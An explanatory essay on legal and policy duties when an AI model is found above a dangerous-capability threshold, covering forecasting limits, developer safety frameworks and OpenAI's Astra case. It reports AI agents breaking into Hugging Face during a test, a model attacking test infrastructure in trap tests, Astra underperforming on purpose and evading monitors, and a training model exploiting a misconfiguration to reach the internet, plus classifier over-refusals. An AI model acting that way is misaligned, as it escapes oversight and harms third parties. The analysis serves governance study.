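# Legal duties after an AI model unexpectedly crosses a capability threshold

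## How a trained model comes to be found above a danger threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as being able to build cyberattacks unaided, at which the developer takes on stronger duties. Those duties may come from a statute or from the developer's own published policy. A model has crossed a threshold if it has the ability described, whether or not anyone has checked. A finding comes later, when the developer or an authority concludes that the model has crossed the threshold or that nobody can rule it out. Weeks or years can pass between the crossing and the finding, while people store, copy, use and build on the model under rules meant for a less dangerous one.

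### One model from first plan to release

Heron is an imaginary language model whose developer plans to give it 500 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training sets their values, called the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. At two bytes per number, Heron's weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive.

The first large training run is pre-training. Heron predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across 20 trillion tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies helped write. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic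 operations. A common rule is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six, which gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Heron.

Long training runs crash, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current weights. Every checkpoint is a working model. By the end of pre-training, the developer may have hundreds of them, and nobody yet thinks of any as a product.

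A pre-trained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. To make it useful, the developer post-trains it, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse some requests. These refusals are among the safeguards, the measures that prevent misuse of the model or unauthorised action by it. The developer then surrounds the finished weights with scaffolding, software that gives Heron a browser, a memory and a command line.

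A team periodically runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do a specified dangerous task. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through tools, prompts or further training. A model can refuse a task it is able to do, so testers often want a version without safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes "helpful only" versions of this kind and snapshots taken at various points in training.

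The developer then makes Heron available to its own staff (internal deployment), then to a few partners, and finally to the public. Customers train it further for their own purposes. Other people may train smaller models on its answers (distillation). All models made from Heron in these ways are its descendants.

### Why forecasts miss

Before the big run, the developer trains small models and extrapolates. The quantity that extrapolates well is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The standard formula is

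$$L(p,d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* the number of tokens, *E* a floor that no amount of scale removes, and the other constants come from fitting the small runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recovered this law from models of only 4 to 34 million parameters. It took a great deal of tuning: with 4 combinations of training settings at each size no law was visible, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one. Even then, they warn, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

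Loss is of limited use for safety forecasts because it averages over everything in the text, so skill at breaking into a server barely affects it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to predict from loss. On the other 28, scores moved noisily, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or stayed flat and then jumped. This undercuts the assumption that a good loss forecast brings a good ability forecast. However, the tasks were ordinary benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and commonsense questions, so the 39% figure does not estimate how often developers will foresee a dangerous skill.

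Some sudden jumps in capability occur because a task has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in success on the whole task. A forecaster who tracked the steps might predict that rise, and there is some evidence that capabilities can be forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws under controlled conditions, though it also describes task forecasts in general as much noisier than loss forecasts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sudden abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely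 unpredictable. However, the forecaster has to pick the right steps to track before knowing which danger is coming.

A second cause of error is that models now gain much of their ability after the training run that the scaling law describes. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Mythos Preview is a striking case. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws; the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus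 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic re-ran the experiment.

These are a developer's figures about its own model, and outsiders could check few of the discovered flaws because over 99% were still unpatched at publication. The remark about Opus 4.6 was also not a forecast of its successor. A clearer example of a forecast that missed comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete alone, measured in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then cut the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later substantially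 exceeded both trends. AISI leaves open whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

Tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. An agent on a long task uses tokens as it reads, plans and retries, and the tester has to set a limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI has found that success on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same absolute amount each time the token budget doubles, so the limit partly determines the score. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens, the trend in task length became about 60% steeper, with a doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. *Frontier Lag*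 (2026) cites a 2024 result from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which better elicitation changed scores on some agent tasks more than a newer model did.

Tests can also overstate a model's danger, just as a low-effort test can hide it. Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap", by which they mostly mean that models do better in tests than in messy real work. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

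### Five routes to a surprise

A developer can learn in at least five ways that a model is more dangerous than expected. The legal difference between them is how much already exists when the developer finds out.

The model may cross the threshold in the middle of training. Suppose Heron's week-nine checkpoint can already do what the threshold describes. The developer then holds that checkpoint and every later one on the training cluster and in backup storage, where a fair number of engineers can reach them. There are no customers or outside partners yet, and few models derived from them beyond internal experiments. Discovering the crossing is least disruptive at this stage, but a half-trained model follows instructions poorly and is awkward to test. Early signs can also be vague. Signs during the training of Mythos Preview pointed to very strong general abilities, and Anthropic responded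 with a 24-hour internal review before wide use by staff. The review was meant to establish whether the model might damage the company's own systems, not whether an outsider could use it to attack somebody else's.

A model may instead cross the threshold during post-training. By then the company has copies of the base model in several places, a family of post-trained versions, and possibly staff who rely on one of them daily. Mythos Preview's timeline fits this pattern, whichever training stage contributed more to its capabilities. Anthropic gave staff an early version on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7, with access for selected partners only. During those six weeks, staff were using the model while testers were still establishing what it could do. Anthropic states that its policy did not require it to withhold the model, and that the model did not cross the policy's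 threshold for automating AI research. The case therefore documents a surprise and a possible order of events, but not a formal threshold crossing that compelled the company to act.

After release, someone may find a tool, prompt or scaffolding that brings out an ability nobody had seen, even though the weights have not changed. By then, Heron has customers, cloud companies that host it, and products that would stop working without it. Other models have also been derived from it, some of them unknown to the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading models. If the developer kept the weights to itself, it can still add filters or cut off access. If it published them for download, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

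Better tests may revise an old result. A corrected test reveals what any well-funded user could have done since Heron's release, whereas a new tool makes Heron more dangerous only from the day someone invents the tool. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a larger token budget could count as either a better test or a new tool. The models in AISI's study of larger budgets included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both already on the market. When a better test puts a released model above the threshold, everything that follows a release is already in place, and so is a written record that the model was safe enough, on which partners and regulators may have relied. The developer may even have retired the model and left its weights in a forgotten archive.

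Finally, a regulator or developer may lower the threshold, even though the model and its test scores have not changed. A regulator might conclude that society's defences are weaker than it had assumed, or a developer that its margin for error was too small. One such change could affect old and new models from several companies, along with their users and any models derived from them. There is little evidence for this route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that allows it to "adjust the alert threshold of our evaluations" if progress outruns its safety buffer. An alert threshold is set below the danger threshold to give early warning, so adjusting it changes when the warning comes without changing what counts as dangerous. This is still the closest example of a lowered threshold in a developer's own rules.

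### Duties that come before the facts

A developer that learns on the eve of release that Heron is dangerous can still fulfill some duties, such as notifying an authority and postponing the launch. Protecting the weights is different, because a thief needs to copy them only once. The right security has to be in place when the cluster writes the first dangerous checkpoint to disk. But the right level of security depends on what Heron can do, which the developer learns by testing weights that already exist. The exposure window is the time during which dangerous weights had less protection than they turned out to need, and later improvements cannot undo that exposure. A duty to consult someone before training a dangerous model fails for the same reason, since the developer cannot know that the model will be dangerous before training it.

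Regulators have therefore looked for a measure available in advance, and have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of operations in the training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which applied until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the EU threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of those chips. No developer uses that much compute by accident, and Heron's developer would know from its first budget that 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU threshold.

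Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a threshold rests largely on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training and calculate it cheaply afterwards. The company that rents out the chips can verify it without seeing trade secrets, and reducing it to stay below the threshold generally produces a weaker model. Capability evaluations track danger better, but they can't serve as a first filter because they need a model to evaluate. In Europe, developers that cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

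Compute cannot settle how dangerous the finished model is, and Heim and Koessler say explicitly that it should not, on its own, decide which protective measures a model finally needs. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also cite 2023 estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At 1%, post-training adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP to Heron's total, too little to change the rounded figure, but it could improve the model as much as raising its training compute to between 3 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 1% figure is probably out of date, because reasoning models need more computation in training as well as in use, but even a much larger share would understate the gain.

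Compute thresholds have other gaps because of how people build and use models. Training methods become more efficient, so a given ability needs less compute each year. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to consider lowering the threshold over time. A model distilled from Heron can acquire much of Heron's skill with a small fraction of the compute. The count also excludes the tokens a user uses in a long attack, which matter so much in AISI's results, because they come after training. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

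A developer still has to decide how heavily to guard a model between the first checkpoint and the first reliable test. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Under such a rule, Heron's developer would start with strong protection and relax it if the tests found no dangerous capability. The rule would also put heavy security around many models that never needed it.

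## What developers' own policies require, and what OpenAI did with Astra

The largest AI developers wrote rules for dangerous models before most legislators did. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three are based on a promise that if a model has a specified ability, the company will put specified protections in place before going further. A company can make this promise without knowing whether it will ever build such a model, but keeping it requires good tests and protections that are ready when a test comes back positive.

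Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before any external launch. A safety case is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google has extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which should help it spot less extreme risks sooner. Google also applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold, so a model that crosses one unnoticed should still have some safeguards.

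### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse. In cybersecurity, that means it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, that means it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity level in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given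 only a broad goal.

The safeguards for the two levels apply at different times because a Critical model could do severe harm without being released. With a High model, the main worry is outsiders, such as criminals who want to run more of the attacks they already know. They can't use the model before its release unless they steal the weights, so OpenAI needs security against theft during development but can leave most misuse safeguards until deployment. For a Critical model, waiting until launch would be too late. OpenAI lists an attack on its own infrastructure among the possible catastrophes, and it wants protection against malicious insiders and against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. However, a High cyber model also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

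For High models, the framework has an appendix of example safeguards and required security practices. For Critical models, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, the company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, a plan that relies on foreseeing when a model will cross the threshold.

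### Anthropic's fallback when protections are not ready

Anthropic planned more explicitly for a surprise. It restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards when it issued the second version of its policy in October 2024 (*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). The archived version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out what would happen if the safeguards fell behind.

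That version tied thresholds to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which were packages of security and deployment measures. Every model had to meet ASL-2. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to meet ASL-3. ASL-3's security measures protected the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but not against a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic also committed to fully reassess existing models after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

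If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could not supply it immediately, the company had to reduce the interim risk promptly. It could first use measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to set up, such as blocking certain answers, sending some topics to a weaker model, or moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If such measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would replace the deployed model with one below the threshold. For weights it could not protect, the policy said, "In the security context, we will delete model weights."

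Withdrawing a model stops users from misusing it, while deleting it prevents later theft, so Anthropic could in principle have had to delete a model that it had never deployed. Deletion does not help if somebody has already taken a copy. To keep the problem from growing, Anthropic would pause any pre-training run that reached comparable ability until ASL-3 security was in place.

Anthropic expected the stronger steps to be rarely necessary, so in practice much depended on the interim measures, which had a lighter approval process, according to the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Before Anthropic could proceed on the basis of full ASL-3 safeguards, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board, had to receive a report and the feedback on it. For interim measures, version 2.2 requires only that the chief executive and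 the officer in charge of the policy share their plan with both bodies.

Anthropic replaced this scheme with version 3 on February 24, 2026. It said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company had agreed to pause development over capability discoveries and then "dialed back that language". Both descriptions are fair. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, confirms in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

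Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment in anticipation of a problem.

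Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly SL4, the second-highest of the five levels on the RAND research institute's scale. For its own models of this kind, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. The policy also requires Risk Reports, some of them with outside review, and public roadmaps whose goals are not "hard commitments". Withdrawal and deletion had been ways to enforce an absolute limit on the risk from Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to keep to that limit whatever its competitors do.

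### Two precautionary activations in 2025

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22, 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could give a novice significant help with such weapons, as it had for earlier models, but it had not established that Opus 4 could do so. Version 2.2, which had taken effect eight days earlier, did not require ASL-3 to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that process the weights.

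OpenAI did something similar on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. It rated the system High for biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models neared the threshold, the company had already outlined stronger safeguards and security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

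In both cases the company had the necessary protections readily available and could launch the product on the day it announced the rating, so a precautionary finding imposed relatively little burden. OpenAI was in a harder position with Astra because its framework contained no Critical standard to apply.

### Astra, August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra, then unreleased, was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case. It was still rebuilding these systems when Astra's test results came in.

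On the night of August 6, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day. A later company post dates the conclusion itself to August 7, and this small difference could matter under a law that counts hours from the conclusion. OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls and let the others continue.

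Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is partly right that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI must add safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that it forecasts will do so, and Astra met that condition by August 7 at the latest. But the requirement to halt development applies to models with Critical capability, and the framework has no clause like Anthropic's that treats "cannot rule out" as a crossing. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards but did not yet have to stop development. OpenAI also chose to tell the public within a day, since it had promised disclosure only for major deployments and Astra was months, or at least weeks, away from one.

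On August 18, OpenAI disclosed more pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

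According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached Critical, and the two-week pause was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. However, the pause covered more than Astra. OpenAI later described it as a response to the Hugging Face incident, although it told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident "specifically". The pause is therefore weak evidence that the threshold itself slowed anything down, and the hold on Astra workloads is better evidence.

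It was also a narrower measure than a halt to development. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the missing Critical standard, so the framework allowed any workload that met them to continue. A stricter reading is that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had settled the standard. The framework doesn't make clear which reading is correct, and under both, OpenAI writes the standard it must meet to end its own halt. OpenAI had also not released the promised update by August 18. It was still planning to "evolve" the framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite in progress.

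OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model and published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer, serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

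Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it linked previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened an HTML file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The ExploitBench score is only indirect evidence about the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. The expert tests are direct evidence, but they cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires zero-days of all severity levels in many critical systems. OpenAI allows itself to decide on the totality of the evidence, and it seems to have chosen the stricter rating because doubt remained.

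OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version allowed only defensive cybersecurity tasks, such as secure code review, and blocked exploit creation. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to trusted defenders through a programme called Daybreak. For a Critical model, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It lists restricting access to trusted users as one of several options, so OpenAI chose this safeguard but was not specifically required to use it.

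### OpenAI as judge of its own compliance

OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company was therefore never publicly in the situation the rule about halting development is meant for, in which a developer has formally rated a model Critical and admits that its safeguards fall short.

Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts have no vote. OpenAI promises independent testing only where it thinks a deployment warrants it and where such testing is available and feasible. For Astra, it committed to having government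 agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities, but such tests do not check whether the company followed its policy.

Some of the published evidence on the safeguards is strong. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring provide further protection if the model does not refuse. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

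Much of the protection depends on monitoring, and OpenAI's tests found weaknesses in it. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Under the framework, once a model is High or Critical in any area, OpenAI's argument for its safeguards must hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that the company has discovered. OpenAI replies that it told the model to evade the monitors in most of these tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is a reasonable answer about the model's tendency to undermine safeguards but a weaker one about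 its ability to do so, which matters if an attacker gains control of the model or if the alignment tests are wrong.

OpenAI has since added checks. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment and again before external release. The company had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the same post, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on September 20 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model's behaviour prompted the stop and no capability threshold was involved, so a policy based only on capability would have been of little use.

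### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

It is not in itself illegal for a company to break its own safety policy unless a statute requires the company to follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act leaves much of the framework's content to the company, but a company that departs from what it wrote can face a penalty. GovAI notes that existing company policies served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

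Developers have responded by keeping their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Californian statute and the EU's code of practice. It described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also covers its statutory duties in separate compliance documents. In a case like Astra's, if the promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document, a regulator would first have to show that this document, or the relevant part of it, belongs to the framework that the statute enforces. The separation also gives companies a reason to keep their strictest promises out of the enforceable text.

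Even a legally enforceable promise is hard to enforce if its wording is vague. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague". It says that the level of assurance needed against misuse or misalignment is unclear, that the listed security principles are too general to show how secure the company is, and that accountability is missing. A court would have the same trouble deciding whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimized a risk. A developer that uses an exception in its policy is also still following the policy. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI would again assess that last condition itself.

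Anthropic's old deletion rule was easier to enforce, at least once its conditions were met, because whether weights still exist is a yes-or-no question. Version 3 relies more on judgement. At each threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties, probably under national regulation, should decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

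## When a crossing counts as having happened

A legal duty under a law on dangerous models could start when the model has the capability, when the developer knows that it does, when the developer should have known, or when an authority declares that it does. The choice of trigger can move the start of the duty by months.

Suppose Heron's pre-training begins on January 4 and lasts 12 weeks. The checkpoint saved on March 5, in week nine, is the first that can build cyberattacks unaided. On April 12, during post-training, an engineer sees Heron break into a practice server that it should not have been able to breach, and mentions this in a chat channel. Nobody follows up, although three weeks would have been enough to tell the right manager and for her team to confirm it. The company finds that Heron has crossed the threshold only on June 14, after scheduled tests. A regulator reads the results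 and declares Heron above the threshold on September 13.

If the ability itself triggers the duty to guard the weights, the duty began on March 5, and the developer was in breach for 101 days before it found out. If the trigger is what the developer should have known, the duty began on May 3. It began on June 14 if the trigger is actual knowledge, and on September 13 if the trigger is a declaration. Suppose a thief copied the weights on May 20. The thief would have the same file in every case, but the developer would have been breaking the law only if the duty began on one of the two earlier dates.

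The ability trigger fits the danger best, but a developer can't start doing something on a date it can't identify. The trigger therefore works for security, where it amounts to a rule of constant precaution, but makes no sense for notification. A declaration has a certain date and the developer can contest it, but the regulator usually depends on the developer's own results, so the declaration comes last. Most of the argument is therefore about the two triggers in between, and about how sure someone must be before they "know".

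### How much proof

A law could impose duties when a model "has reached" a threshold, when it "probably has", or when the developer "cannot rule out" that it has. The same test results can satisfy one of these standards but not another.

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of at least 10% on a specified attack. Testers give Heron 20 independent attempts and it fails them all. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

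$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

A model that fails all 20 test attempts could still have a success rate of about 14%. At that rate, a criminal who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 29 straight failures to rule out a rate of 10% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1%.

The table applies the three standards to different test results. "Has reached" here means 95% confidence that the success rate is above 10%. "Probably has" means a probability above one half that the rate is above 10%, assuming every success rate was equally likely before the test. "Cannot rule out" applies unless there is 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

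| Successes in 20 attempts | Has reached | Probably has | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No (11%) | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes (85%) | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes (99%) | Yes |

These figures account only for chance. If all 20 attempts failed because the testers used a poor tool or too small a token budget, another 279 failures with the same setup would prove very little. Thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level describe an ability without giving a success rate, so someone has to choose a rate before doing the calculation.

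A precautionary standard leads to the opposite mistake. A model that can never carry out the attack will fail all 20 attempts, and the developer still "cannot rule out" a crossing. Failing 29 attempts would clear the model. But a model with a 2% success rate, far below the threshold, has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts, and one success is enough to keep the upper bound above 10%. The developer would then have to pay for security and accept delays that the model didn't need, unless it paid for more tests.

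Over-caution also harms users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model. *Grounded*, by aicentral, reports that The Register documented refusals of innocuous prompts. The complaints were about filters rather than a mistaken finding that the model had crossed a threshold, but customers of a wrongly classified model could face the same refusals.

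It seems sensible for the standard of proof to depend on how burdensome the duty is and whether its effects can be reversed. Notifying a regulator or moving weights to a safer server does little damage if the finding is wrong, so "cannot rule out", the wording OpenAI used for Astra, is enough. Deleting the weights is irreversible and should need much stronger proof. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gets a similar result by varying the capability threshold, proposing that a government-run AI project should have to report abilities at a level well below the one that would require it to pause.

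Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* puts the burden of doubt on the developer. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A signatory whose only evidence is 20 failed attempts would therefore have to justify relying on it. However, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

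### The reward for not testing

The main objection to a knowledge trigger is that it rewards developers for not testing. Suppose stronger security and a late launch would cost Heron's developer $100 million, and the developer thinks a test has a 30% chance of showing a crossing. Testing then has an expected cost of $30 million plus the cost of the test. If the developer doesn't test, no duty begins and it pays nothing.

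A company that wanted to avoid confirming a crossing would probably still test its model. It could more easily run 20 attempts instead of 300, set a low token budget, schedule the difficult tests for after the launch, or let an investigation continue without recording a conclusion. These would all look like ordinary engineering decisions to an outsider.

Developers have other reasons to test, such as learning what they can sell and whether a model might damage their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published commercially inconvenient findings. But both companies had already publicly promised to test, and a law also has to work for developers that would prefer not to.

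The ability trigger still gives developers a reason not to test if nobody else is likely to find out about the crossing. Heron's developer would be in breach from March 5 whether or not it tested, but a test in June would produce evidence of the breach. Lawmakers can respond by making tests compulsory, treating a careless developer as if it knew of the crossing, or reducing the penalty for developers that come forward. Existing rules show how each of these works.

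### Compulsory tests during training

Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. They must run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. A worrying result can lead to a broader or full assessment.

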